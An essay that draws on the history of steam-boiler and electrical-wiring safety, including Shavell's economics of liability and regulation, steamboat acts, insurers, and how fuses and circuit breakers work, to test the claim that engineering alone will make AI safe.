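# Circuit Breakers, Antivirus Software and AI: What the History of Technology Safety Shows About Engineering and Regulation

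## The claim that engineering, not regulation, makes technology safe

Some people argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will become safe in the way that electricity and computer networks did. In their view, engineers will find and fix the faults, customers will avoid harmful products, and governments will have little to add. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that "the market forces are already there" and that no new laws are needed, according to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*.

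In its strongest form, the argument starts with a new technology causing accidents that nobody foresaw. The engineers who built the thing that failed are usually best placed to understand the accident, and they devise an engineering countermeasure, meaning a device or design change that prevents a known kind of failure or limits its harm. The usual examples are antivirus software and the fuse and circuit breaker, which cut off an electric current when it grows too strong. Buyers prefer the safer product and insurers charge more to cover the dangerous one, so after some years the countermeasure becomes ordinary practice. On this account, legislators act late and mostly write into law what competent firms already do, and people then credit the law with safety it did not produce.

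Economists who favour markets add that safety costs money and that people do not want an unlimited amount of it. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, observes that buyers often pass over the safest ladder and drive small cars instead of heavy ones. A legislator who demands more safety than buyers would choose makes them pay for something they value at less than its cost. But another Cato Institute article gives public agencies the task of correcting market failures, preferably through flexible rules that set a performance goal and leave the design open. *History's message about regulating AI*, an essay from the research organisation Brookings, goes further. It describes innovators as making the rules in a time of technological change, but only until their rules begin to infringe on the public interest, when government oversight becomes important.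 The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often and how badly markets fail to supply safety.

### Invention and adoption

The slogan "engineering, not regulation" merges two questions. One is who invents the remedy. The other is what makes people adopt it.

Engineers invent nearly all safety devices, and hardly anybody who favours regulation denies it. But a device protects people only if somebody pays for it, installs it and keeps it working, on old machines as well as new ones, and the person who has to pay may not be the person who would get hurt. We therefore cannot tell whether law was necessary from a history that records only who invented what.

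Three dates help show how much a safety law mattered: when a workable remedy existed, when it protected most of the people at risk, and when the law began to require it. If most owners had adopted the remedy before the law arrived, the law codified existing practice. If adoption was patchy for decades and rose soon after enforcement began, the law probably contributed to the increase. The comparison is never conclusive, since firms that expect a law may adopt the remedy early, and the disaster that prompts legislators to act also frightens customers and insurers. Regulation can also encourage invention, because inventors have more reason to work on a device that somebody will have to buy.

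### The routes to adoption

People come to adopt a safety measure by five main routes: customer demand, insurance, private standards, liability and regulation.

Customer demand is the simplest incentive to make products safe. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School whose work underlies much of this field, explains when it works in an encyclopedia article, *liability for accidents* (2008). If customers know a product's risks perfectly, they will pay less for a risky product, so the manufacturer has the right incentive to make it safe even without liability law. If they misjudge the risk, the incentive weakens. Customer demand also protects only customers. Pedestrians do not choose the brakes on a stranger's car, and the neighbours of a polluting factory may never buy anything from it. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide how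 much safety to buy.

Insurers have their own motive to promote safety, because they pay for the losses. They can refuse to cover a dangerous building or machine, or charge less when the owner has taken precautions. This works better when an insurer can check the precautions, so insurance is better at encouraging safety devices than careful habits. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, contrasts the installation of a safety device, which an insurer can often verify cheaply, with the training of operators at a nuclear plant, which it may be unable to judge. In the training case, insurance can even reduce safety, because an owner with full cover has less reason to be careful.

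Customer demand and insurance are both market responses, meaning safety that people buy or supply because customers, insurers or investors reward it, rather than because the law requires it. A private standard is a technical rule written by an industry, insurance or professional body. Nobody has to follow it unless a contract or law requires it, but a manufacturer may do so to reassure buyers.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. Under strict liability, one of its two main forms, the injurer pays whenever he causes harm. Under negligence, the other, he pays only if he took less care than a court considers due. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. This matters for new technology because, as Shavell explains, courts in negligence cases ask how carefully a firm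 acted, but seldom whether it should have carried on the activity at all, or on so large a scale. A firm can therefore meet the court's standard of care and still do too much of a dangerous activity. Shavell mentions research and development as an example of behaviour that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care.

Regulation, finally, is a binding public rule that applies before harm occurs, such as a duty to submit to inspection.

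In practice these routes overlap. When a city council enacts a code that a private body wrote, the private standard becomes regulation. Both sides of the argument can claim the result, because engineers wrote the rule and the city made people follow it. Much liability insurance exists because courts make injurers pay, so when an insurer insists on a precaution, the pressure comes partly from the law. Anyone who says that existing liability makes new law unnecessary is also relying on older law. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter published by the National Academy of Engineering, describes judges in cases about toxic substances, product defects and medical malpractice turning their courts into something like small regulatory agencies.

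### Shavell's four determinants

If market responses are not enough, society still has to choose between making injurers pay after harm occurs and setting rules beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine the choice: how much private parties and a public authority each know about the risk, whether injurers might be unable to pay in full, whether they might not be sued, and administrative cost.

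The best argument for leaving engineers alone is that they may know more about the risks of their work than a regulator does. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that each firm knows how much harm it might cause, while the regulator knows only how that harm varies across the whole group. The regulator has to set one standard for every firm, and the best he can do is fit it to the average one. The safer firms then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little. Liability avoids this error because each firm adjusts its care to its own risk. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the hazard that the firms do not. If the firms underestimate the danger, they will take too little care, and a public standard can correct the mistake. Neither version describes a technology so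 new that firms and regulators are equally ignorant of its risks.

The injurer's ability to pay matters because a court cannot collect money that a firm does not have. The chance of a suit matters too, because victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or the harm may be spread so thinly that none of them goes to court. In theory, courts can make up for missing suits by raising the damages. If victims sue successfully in only one case out of four, a firm that pays four times the harm in that case faces an expected cost equal to the harm it causes. But this works only if the firm can afford the multiplied sum.

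Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when somebody has been harmed, whereas regulators have to write rules and inspect premises even in years when nothing goes wrong. But each court case is expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system consumes a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. The chapter on *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* recommends the courts for very improbable events, because regulating every remote danger would cost too much, but it also counts a company's inability to pay as a reason to regulate. These recommendations conflict for a rare catastrophe, which is both improbable and too costly for the company to pay for, and the choice between them depends entirely on the size of the stakes.

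Shavell thought that actual practice fitted his scheme fairly well. In the 1983 working-paper version, he concluded that liability should mainly govern the ordinary accidents that fill the courts, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. He was judging activities whose risks were already familiar, so the four determinants would have to be worked through again for a new technology.

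### A firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause

Of the four, the ability to pay makes the greatest difference when the possible harm is very large. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof if he cannot pay for the harm he might cause, and so is only partly deterred by liability. The reasoning takes two lines of algebra. Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. Society does best when the firm chooses *x* to minimise

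x + p(x) · h

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. The firm, however, can lose no more than its assets, *y*, and victims sue it only with some probability, *q*. So it chooses *x* to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) means the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two expressions are the same and liability works perfectly. Otherwise the firm takes too little care.

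Suppose a firm has $10 billion in assets, and that this is the most its owners could lose. Each year it runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm to other people. A precaution that costs $100 million a year would remove the risk.

| Expected cost per year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| To society as a whole | $1 billion | $100 million |
| To the firm | at most $10 million | $100 million |

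The expected harm is $1 trillion divided by 1,000, or $1 billion a year, so society would gain $900 million a year from the precaution. But the firm's expected liability is $10 billion divided by 1,000, or $10 million a year, so it saves $90 million a year by going without the precaution, and more if victims might not sue. Even careful managers who know the odds exactly may therefore decline it.

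The firm would take the precaution only if it had at least $100 billion to lose, or if customers would pay an extra $90 million a year for the safer product, which is unlikely when most of the victims are strangers to them. The liability rule makes no difference here because the precaution removes the whole risk, so under either rule the firm compares spending $100 million with an expected loss of $10 million. In general, though, Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes due care escapes liability entirely instead of only making it less likely.

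The firm would not buy full insurance voluntarily either. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $1 billion a year, and 99 percent of it would pay for losses beyond the firm's means. In Shavell's smaller example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70 percent of the premium on losses he could not have paid himself. In his model, injurers who do not mind risk buy no cover when their assets are less than the harm, and cautious ones buy none if their assets are low enough. Few firms would therefore choose to insure against possible harm that far exceeds their assets.

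The known remedies all require law. They include minimum assets for anyone who wants to carry on the activity, compulsory insurance, liability for other parties with some control over the firm, criminal penalties and safety regulation. Each has drawbacks. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that asset and insurance requirements can shut out some firms that ought to be allowed to operate, and that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care if insurers cannot observe how careful their clients are. In the example, the insurer would also need $1 trillion to honour the policy.

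Regulation is not the right answer everywhere. In the 1983 model, liability alone is best when firms can pay in full and victims always sue. When liability gives firms somewhat weaker incentives, it is usually best to combine it with regulation. The regulatory standard should then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of suits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. Regulation alone is best only when liability's incentives are very weak. An industry of firms like the one above, each bearing 1 percent of the harm it might cause, would be close to that point. Even then, the result assumes that the regulator knows which precaution works and can enforce it.

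### When an analogy counts as evidence

The four determinants lead to different conclusions for different technologies, so the fact that one technology became safe is weak evidence about another unless the two share the features that made the first one safe. Four similarities matter most.

For a historical comparison to hold, the cause of harm has to be similar. A fuse works in any building because the danger it guards against, too much current in a wire, is the same everywhere and easy to detect. People who write malware, however, change it to get past antivirus software. The fuse is therefore a reasonable comparison only for technologies that fail in a few well-understood ways and don't attract deliberate attack.

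Engineers need fast feedback to make a technology safe. They learn quickly when a fault appears soon after installation and investigators can trace it. If the fault stays hidden for years, many copies of the design may be in use before anyone knows. The pace of adoption also matters. Brookings gives the example of the spindle, an early industrial machine that took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which gave societies time to adjust.

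Earlier technologies are a good guide to AI safety only if the worst cases are of comparable size. Learning from accidents is tolerable if each accident is small enough to survive and to pay for. It works poorly for a technology whose first serious failure could be enormous. Larger possible harms also make firms more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe.

The comparison also holds only if the incentives are similar. A householder has a reason to install a fuse even without a law, because it protects his own house, but a firm whose failures mainly harm strangers has much less reason to install safeguards.

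An analogy that holds in only some of these respects supports a narrower conclusion. A similar cause and quick feedback are reasons to expect that engineers will find a remedy. Whether firms will adopt it without a legal duty depends far more on how bad the worst case is and who bears the loss.

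## Steam boilers, 1800 to 1915: known remedies and slow adoption

People have argued over who should make dangerous machines safe since at least the time of the first high-pressure steam boilers. James Watt, whose engines powered much of early British industry, used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi) and opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and economical. Steamboat owners were the first to use them widely, and many of the boats blew up. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, tells this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), reprinted in the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

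### Why boilers burst

A boiler is a closed iron vessel with a fire beneath it. The pressure inside keeps the water liquid well above its ordinary boiling point, so when the iron tears, some of the water turns to steam at once and blows the vessel apart. A cubic foot of boiling water at 60 to 70 psi holds about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder, according to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), a thesis on steamboat inspection.

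The simplest cause of a boiler explosion is too much pressure, which builds up when the fire makes steam faster than it can escape. At Greenwich in 1803, the boy who had learned to work an engine went off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. The historian Richard Hills, quoted in the blog post *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), calls this "the usual tale".

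A boiler can also burst at its normal pressure if the water runs low. Water cools the iron, so any part of the shell it no longer covers overheats and weakens. On early steamboats, the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. This is why most explosions happened at or near docks, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). The other causes are corrosion, which thins the plates until they fail at a pressure they had carried for years, and poor iron, which may make a boiler too weak from the start.

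| Remedy | How it works | Cause it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety valve | A weight or spring holds a lid shut until the steam is strong enough to lift it | Too much pressure | The crew can weigh it down, or it can stick |
| Fusible plug | A plug of soft alloy melts when it overheats and lets steam escape | Low water | The alloy can change with use and fail to melt |
| Water gauge | Taps at different heights, or a glass tube, show the water level | Low water | Taps are hard to read, and glass can cloud or clog |
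| Hydrostatic test | An inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps it above its working pressure | Corrosion and poor iron | It finds only the weakness present that day |

The hydrostatic test is safe because water hardly compresses and so stores little energy. A weak boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding.

None of these devices deals with every cause of explosions. Marten (1872), in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, attributed only 114 of 1,046 explosions to low water, scale on the plates or a badly set boiler. On his figures, a perfect fusible plug would have prevented at most about one explosion in nine. Plugs could also fail. Farm Collector, a magazine about old machinery, describes one whose filling stayed solid when a metallurgical laboratory heated it above 1,000°F.

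### The experiments at the Franklin Institute

For decades, boiler operators misunderstood why boilers exploded. Some believed that water inside an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. Others thought that fresh water flashed into steam when it met hot metal, or that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler.

In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed about 60 people, and Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Steamboat owners and officers refused to help his two investigators, saying the matter was none of the government's business. Ingham then offered the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, money for experiments. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* puts their estimated cost at about $1,500 and calls this the first federal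 funding of private research.

Alexander Dallas Bache led the work. He and his colleagues built a small glass boiler and an iron one three feet long, both with thermometers and gauges. Injecting water into a hot boiler lowered the pressure, and injecting more lowered it further. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry and found that a slow rise in pressure could be as destructive as a sudden one. In tests of fusible plugs, steam pressure forced some of the metals out of the alloy, which made the plugs unreliable. Bache therefore enclosed the alloy in a metal tube, so that heat could reach it but pressure could not. A second group measured the strength of boiler metals at high temperatures.

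The Institute reported in 1836 and 1837, but few people on the rivers read the results. Langlois and colleagues note that the separate printing of the report on explosions ran to only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of long extracts. Some engineers were still not interested. According to a captain whom Bernhardt cites, the engineer of the *Knoxville* was offered a pamphlet on boiler explosions earlier on the day she exploded at New Orleans in December 1850, and turned it down, saying that he understood his business.

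### The acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, soon after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required an inspection every six months but did not specify what the inspector should check. His only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also tried to strengthen liability by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too few assets to pay damages, the weakness in liability that Shavell later analysed.

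The act of 1852 was much more specific. It set up the federal Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors had to test every passenger boat's boilers each year at one and a half times their working pressure, which could not exceed 110 psi. Boats had to carry safety valves, one in a locked case, and pumps that could supply enough water. Manufacturers had to stamp boiler iron with its quality, and engineers and pilots now needed a licence.

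Some steamboat owners wanted parts of this law. Western owners preferred inspections paid for by the government, and owners also pushed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing shifted some of the cost of training away from owners, or that it removed the temptation to hire cheaper, unqualified engineers when competitors did. The owners also got Congress to drop the 1838 rule on negligence.

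Regulators also made a bad technical choice. The Treasury Department promoted the Evans safety guard, an automatic alarm that depended on a fusible alloy, and had installed it on hundreds of boats by 1855. Bernhardt concludes that the device apparently worked badly. Engineers called it a nuisance, but their complaints alone would be weak evidence because they resented its interference with their control of the machinery. Government chemists also spent years trying to make an accurate alloy, and by the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly given up on the guard.

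### Deaths before and after 1852

The historian John Burke, in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), presented regulation as the remedy for the failure of an unregulated steamboat industry. Langlois and colleagues tested this account with better data from the western rivers, where about four-fifths of American steamboat explosions happened. The totals below come from multiplying their yearly accident rates by their traffic estimates. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

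| Western rivers | 1837–44 | 1845–52 | 1853–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 74 | 103 | 47 |
| Deaths from explosions | 777 | 1,191 | 578 |
| Person-miles (billions) | 6.0 | 12.0 | 20.8 |
| Explosions per billion person-miles | 12.4 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Deaths per billion person-miles | 130 | 99 | 28 |

Deaths fell by half after the act even though traffic grew by more than 70 percent, so the risk to each traveller fell by almost three-quarters. But the risk was already falling before 1852. Between the first two periods, deaths rose by half, which gave newspapers more disasters to report, even though deaths per mile fell by a quarter.

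A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. In the years just before 1852, many boats acquired "doctor pumps", which kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was stopped. Wrought iron replaced cast iron in the ends of boilers, and glassmakers found a way to stop gauge tubes from clouding. The Patent Commissioner's report had also just appeared.

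To allow for the earlier improvement, Langlois and colleagues estimated how the explosion rate would have changed if the pattern from before the 1852 act had continued. Their estimates imply about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The 1838 act had no detectable effect. The estimated benefit of the 1852 act shrinks from about 17 explosions avoided in 1853 to about 4 in 1860, so the act may partly have brought forward improvements that would have come anyway. Projecting a trend eight years ahead is risky. Their statistical tests also found a drop, though a less certain one, when they dated the change to 1854 or 1856.

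According to Bernhardt, David Denault found no proof in his 1993 dissertation that the inspection service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries, and he gave more credit to federal research on boiler materials. The 1994 paper, which he co-wrote, does find a large effect from the act, but still suggests that research may have mattered more. This is conjecture, because none of the paper's statistical models includes a measure of research.

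The evidence that the act reduced explosions is therefore fairly strong, but its effect on deaths is harder to measure because an explosion on one crowded boat can account for most of a year's deaths. Yearly deaths on the western rivers ranged from 10 in 1853 to 137 in 1859, and in 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,000 people. The counts also disagree. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* gives 80 deaths from explosions that year, whereas the western-river estimates alone imply 111.

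### Insurers and boilers on land

The 1852 act did not apply to factories or railways. In a count that Scientific American printed in March 1881, most explosions were on land. There were 47 at sawmills and other woodworking plants and only 15 on vessels of all kinds. The explosions in that count killed 259 people.

Private insurers did much of the early work on these boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, combined insurance with regular inspection, which gave it a direct interest in finding corroded plates. Boilers suit insurance well because an inspector can check their condition. Hartford also spread knowledge among boiler owners through its magazine, *The Locomotive*. A contributor to the online discussion *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852* who had read roughly a century of issues found them full of research, technical advice,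 inspection statistics and accounts of explosions.

Hartford's inspectors could protect only the people near boilers whose owners bought a policy. An owner who ran an old boiler hard and had few assets had little reason to buy insurance, and his workers and neighbours bore much of the risk. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, according to Leveson. The United States had about twice as many people, which cannot explain 27 times as many deaths, though a fair comparison would also need the number of boilers in each country. Leveson attributes the British record to strict enforcement of safety standards late in the nineteenth century. But British insurers also inspected boilers, and Marten, who compiled the records of explosions, was chief engineer of one such company.

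In 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed dozens of people. The state responded with detailed boiler rules. If other states had written different rules, it would have been a nuisance for manufacturers that sold nationwide. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a uniform boiler code in 1914–15, and states then adopted it into law. Fire insurers had by then developed similar private rules for electric wiring.

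### Who invented the remedies, and what spread them

Engineers and craftsmen invented the devices that made boilers safer. Government helped pay for the research, and its rules probably encouraged invention too. The 1852 act required steam gauges, and inventors received about 30 patents for them between 1850 and 1860, compared with almost none before 1850.

Adoption of a remedy depended on what the owner and crew had to give up for it. Doctor pumps and stronger boiler ends became common without a federal requirement, perhaps because they protected the owner's boat without limiting its power. A locked safety valve stopped the crew from raising the pressure to go faster. In 1817 a committee in Philadelphia recommended locked valves and pressure tests for boilers, but the state legislature ignored it. Congress required both 35 years later, in 1852.

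On land, insurers had been inspecting boilers for almost five decades when the ASME code appeared. They showed that regular inspection was practical, and they had a financial reason to do it well. Lawmakers could then require inspections even for owners who would not have paid for them voluntarily.

### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson told this story as a warning to software engineers. In her account, engine builders used high-pressure steam before anyone understood what happened inside a boiler, and the safety valve and fusible plug worked less well than expected, partly because engineers had misunderstood what caused explosions. She argued that programmers were repeating the mistake by using computers to control dangerous machines before they understood why software fails.

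The comparison between boilers and software works best for safety devices that depend on an unchecked assumption. Nancy Leveson's main example is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer follows the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from electronic hardware, where several copies of a part are unlikely to wear out at the same moment. But programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake, and a series of experiments cast doubt on the assumption that their errors are independent. Like the early fusible plug, the method was meant to protect against a kind of failure that its designers had not studied closely enough.

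Steamboat crews overrode safety devices to get more work out of an engine. Similarly, the designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted its software. In the late 1980s, the machine gave six people massive overdoses. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software was still often replacing hardware safety devices.

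The explosion rate per person-mile on the western rivers was about one-seventh as high in 1850–52 as in 1825–27, so her history is less convincing when it treats the growing number of explosions as a sign that the early remedies had failed. Much of the improvement came from mechanics who made better joints, pumps and plates without a sound theory of why boilers exploded. Trial and error can make a machine much safer before science explains it, although people died while the mechanics were learning.

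Software also lacks a good equivalent of the hydrostatic test. A boiler that holds 165 psi has a margin of strength at 110 psi, so one severe test gives an inspector confidence about a wide range of ordinary use. A program that handles a thousand difficult inputs correctly can still fail on an easy one that nobody tried. A mistake in a program is also present in every copy, whereas a weak plate is usually a fault in one boiler.

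## Electric wiring, 1880 to 1940: fuses, circuit breakers, insurers and codes

Electric light reached American mills and shops around 1880. In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of the city's fire insurers, that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". The textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* quotes his letter and adds that New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year.

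Engineers understood these fires much better than steamboat crews had understood explosions. The English physicist James Joule had worked out how a current heats a wire in the early 1840s, about forty years before Edison opened his first power stations. A good remedy therefore existed almost from the start, but it was harder to get people to install it and not tamper with it afterwards.

### How wiring starts fires

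A wire gives off heat at a rate equal to the square of the current multiplied by the wire's resistance:

heat = current² × resistance

A metre of common 14-gauge copper wire has a resistance of about 0.0083 ohm. At 15 amperes it gives off about 1.9 watts of heat, which escapes easily into the air. At 60 amperes, four times the current, it gives off sixteen times the heat, about 30 watts. Inside a wall that heat cannot escape fast enough, so the wire gets hotter until its covering chars or catches fire. In *Electrical Fire Hazards*, a lecture to insurance men in Hartford, Day (1918) describes how the flame then travels along the wire to whatever else will burn.

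Too much current flows for one of two reasons. In an overload, somebody has connected more lamps or a larger motor than the wires can safely supply. In a short circuit, the two wires of a circuit touch, so the current bypasses the lamp whose resistance normally limits it. Suppose they touch 20 metres from a 110-volt supply. The only resistance is then that of 40 metres of copper, about 0.33 ohm, so the current rises to about 330 amperes. Each metre of wire gives off about 900 watts, enough to heat the copper by more than 100°C in a second. Resistance elsewhere in the supply would reduce these figures somewhat, but there would still be almost no time to act, whereas an overload leaves minutes or hours.

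Some electrical fires start without an unusually large current. A loose screw or a badly made splice resists the current at one point, and that point can become hot enough to ignite the insulation while the rest of the wire stays cool. Electricity can also jump a gap as an arc, a continuous spark that can melt metal.

Day describes an arc that set fire to a house in Boston's Back Bay that had no electric lighting. A wire had touched a gas pipe somewhere underground or in a neighbouring building. The current followed the pipe into the basement, where it jumped to a water pipe, melted a hole and lit the gas. Better wiring in the house could not have protected its owner, because the fault was in somebody else's wiring.

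### How a fuse works

A fuse is a short metal link that carries the same current as the wire it protects but melts more readily. At ordinary currents the link warms a little, but it loses heat fast enough to stay well below its melting point. When the current rises too far, the link gains heat faster than it can lose it and melts at its hottest point. A brief arc crosses the gap and burns the ends back until the gap is too wide for the arc to cross. The current then stops until somebody replaces the fuse.

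The larger the current, the faster the link melts. A small overload may take minutes to melt it, while a short circuit takes a fraction of a second. This suits the wire, which can also withstand a small overload for a while but not a large one.

Edison patented a "safety conductor" for electric lights in 1880. The early fuses he and others sold were bare strips or wires that could start fires. Day shows one type of holder whose thin mica cover broke when the fuse blew, letting molten metal fly out. Makers later sealed the link inside a tube or a screw-in plug. Day warned inspectors to keep even these enclosed fuses away from dust, gas and loose fibres, because the hot gases could tear the casing apart.

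### How a circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker is a switch with a latch that holds it shut against a spring. Household breakers have two separate parts that can release the latch, which lets the spring open the switch.

A bimetal strip protects against overloads. It is made of two bonded metals, one of which expands more than the other when heated. Current warms the strip and bends it, and if it bends far enough, it pushes the latch aside. A slight overload bends it slowly, so a motor can briefly draw extra current as it starts without shutting off the circuit.

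The strip would react too slowly to a short circuit, so the current also passes through a coil of wire, which acts as a magnet. At ordinary currents the magnet is too weak to open the switch. At several times the normal limit, it pulls a piece of iron against the latch and opens the switch, typically within about a hundredth of a second. An arc forms between the contacts as they separate, and nearby metal plates split it up and cool it. After dealing with the fault, someone can reset the handle.

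Edison described an early form of circuit breaker in an 1879 patent application, but his lighting system used fuses, which were much cheaper. For decades, breakers were used mainly in power stations and factories. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897 called for a breaker in each line leaving a street railway's power plant, where the attendant could see and reach it. In 1924 the Swiss company Brown, Boveri & Cie patented a small breaker for household circuits, designed by Hugo Stotz, that combined thermal and magnetic releases. In the United States, most new houses had fuses until after the Second World War.

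### Four features that let a fuse work

Different mistakes can overload a circuit, but all of them raise the current. A fuse therefore has to respond only to current, which is easy to measure.

It also helps that engineers know how much current is dangerous. The 1897 Code allowed 12 amperes in a 14-gauge wire with rubber insulation and 16 amperes in one with a weatherproof covering. According to a note in the Code, the limit for rubber was lower because heat slowly spoils it, not because 12 amperes might set it alight. The 12-ampere limit therefore included a margin of safety, and it applied to every rubber-insulated 14-gauge wire in the country. A fuse could be rated no higher than the wire's limit, but a circuit breaker could be set about 30 percent above it, where the wire gives off about 69 percent more heat.

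A fuse works independently of the equipment it protects. Its metal link melts at the same temperature even if a motor has jammed or the insulation has rotted. The feed pump on an early steamboat, by contrast, depended on the engine.

Finally, cutting the power puts an electric circuit in a safe state. A wire with no current cannot overheat, and a household can usually put up with a dark room. Stopping a steamboat's engine did not make its boiler safe in the same way. Cutting the power is a worse option where people depend on it, as in a hospital or a lift.

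A fuse gives little protection against dangers that do not involve a large current. A loose connection may smoulder while carrying a normal current, and an arc behind a light fitting can ignite the insulation before the fuse melts. A tenth of an ampere can kill a person, and a 15-ampere fuse allows 150 times as much, so protection against shock came only with later devices that detect something other than a large current.

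### Coins and oversized fuses

Anyone could bypass a fuse with a piece of metal. According to Day, an owner would typically add lamps to a circuit until the fuse blew, as it was designed to. Somebody would then fit a larger fuse or bridge the gap with copper wire, a hairpin or a strip of lead. The lights came back on, but the wires later overheated. Investigators of one fire found pennies across the blown fuses, and Day himself had found ten-cent pieces.

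One of his cases cost $8,000. An electrician had wired the building correctly for 16-candle-power lamps, and the occupants later replaced them with 150-candle-power ones. The branch circuits should have had 10-ampere fuses but had 30-ampere ones, which would let the wires give off nine times as much heat before the fuses melted. Strips of lead bridged the main fuses, so those offered no protection.

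People bypassed fuses for much the same reason that steamboat crews had weighed down safety valves. They got something they wanted at once, and the accident might never happen. Someone who bypassed a fuse was often only trying to turn the lights back on, and may not have known the risk. The habit lasted for decades. Around 1930, the insurer Lumber Mutual was still warning sawmill and lumberyard owners about improperly bridged fuses in its advertisement *When Fire Rides on the Wires*.

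The ordinary American screw-in fuse made the problem worse, because a 30-ampere fuse fitted the same socket as a 15-ampere one. Manufacturers responded with a tamper-resistant fuse that needs an adapter. Once an electrician screws the adapter into the socket, it locks in place and accepts only fuses in the right size range. The design also makes it hard to bridge the contacts with a coin. German manufacturers had used the same principle since early in the century, with rings that kept a larger fuse from touching the contact. Other fuses had a built-in delay so that the surge from a starting motor did not blow them, which removed one of the better reasons for fitting a larger fuse.

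Unlike fuses, circuit breakers can be reset at no cost, so nobody needs a coin to restore power. In most designs, the switch opens internally even if someone holds or ties the handle in the "on" position. An owner can still install a breaker that is too large for the wire, but that takes more work than putting a penny in a fuse socket.

These improvements reached old buildings slowly because someone had to change a socket or panel that seemed to be working. The current Code allows ordinary screw-in fuses only as replacements in existing installations that show no sign of tampering or oversized fuses.

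### The mill insurers

New England's textile mills were among the first large users of electric light, and their insurers were unusually well prepared for it. The mill owners had set up mutual companies, in which customers insure one another and share the losses. *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) describes how these companies worked. When Edward Atkinson became president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual in 1878, inspectors visited each mill about once a year. He and his colleagues introduced quarterly inspections, tabulated the causes of past fires and cancelled the policies of mills they could not bring up to standard.

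The first tabulation pointed to broken lanterns, and the inspectors then found that none of the lanterns in use were safe. Atkinson's company spent five years helping a manufacturer develop a good, cheap one. He could recall no considerable loss since then from a faulty lantern in any mill the company insured. An ordinary insurer would have had less reason to do this. Atkinson once asked the president of a prosperous Boston company whether it insured cotton mills, and he replied that it would insure them "to burn up at a very low rate".

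The mutual companies approached electric light in the same way. According to *NEC History*, an unsigned summary, one insurer had reported 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills by 1881, or roughly one mill in three if no mill had more than one fire. The textbook's figure of 23 fires for all of New England probably comes from this report. The number must have alarmed the insurers, because a mutual company's members paid for its losses, and the insurers soon issued rules for wiring.

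New York's fire insurers adopted their own rules on 19 October 1881. Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999), which reproduces a history written around 1950, prints all seven. Anyone who wanted to use electric light also had to apply to the insurers. The application had to state the number of lamps and include a three-foot sample of the wire, with an electrician's certificate of how much current the wire could carry.

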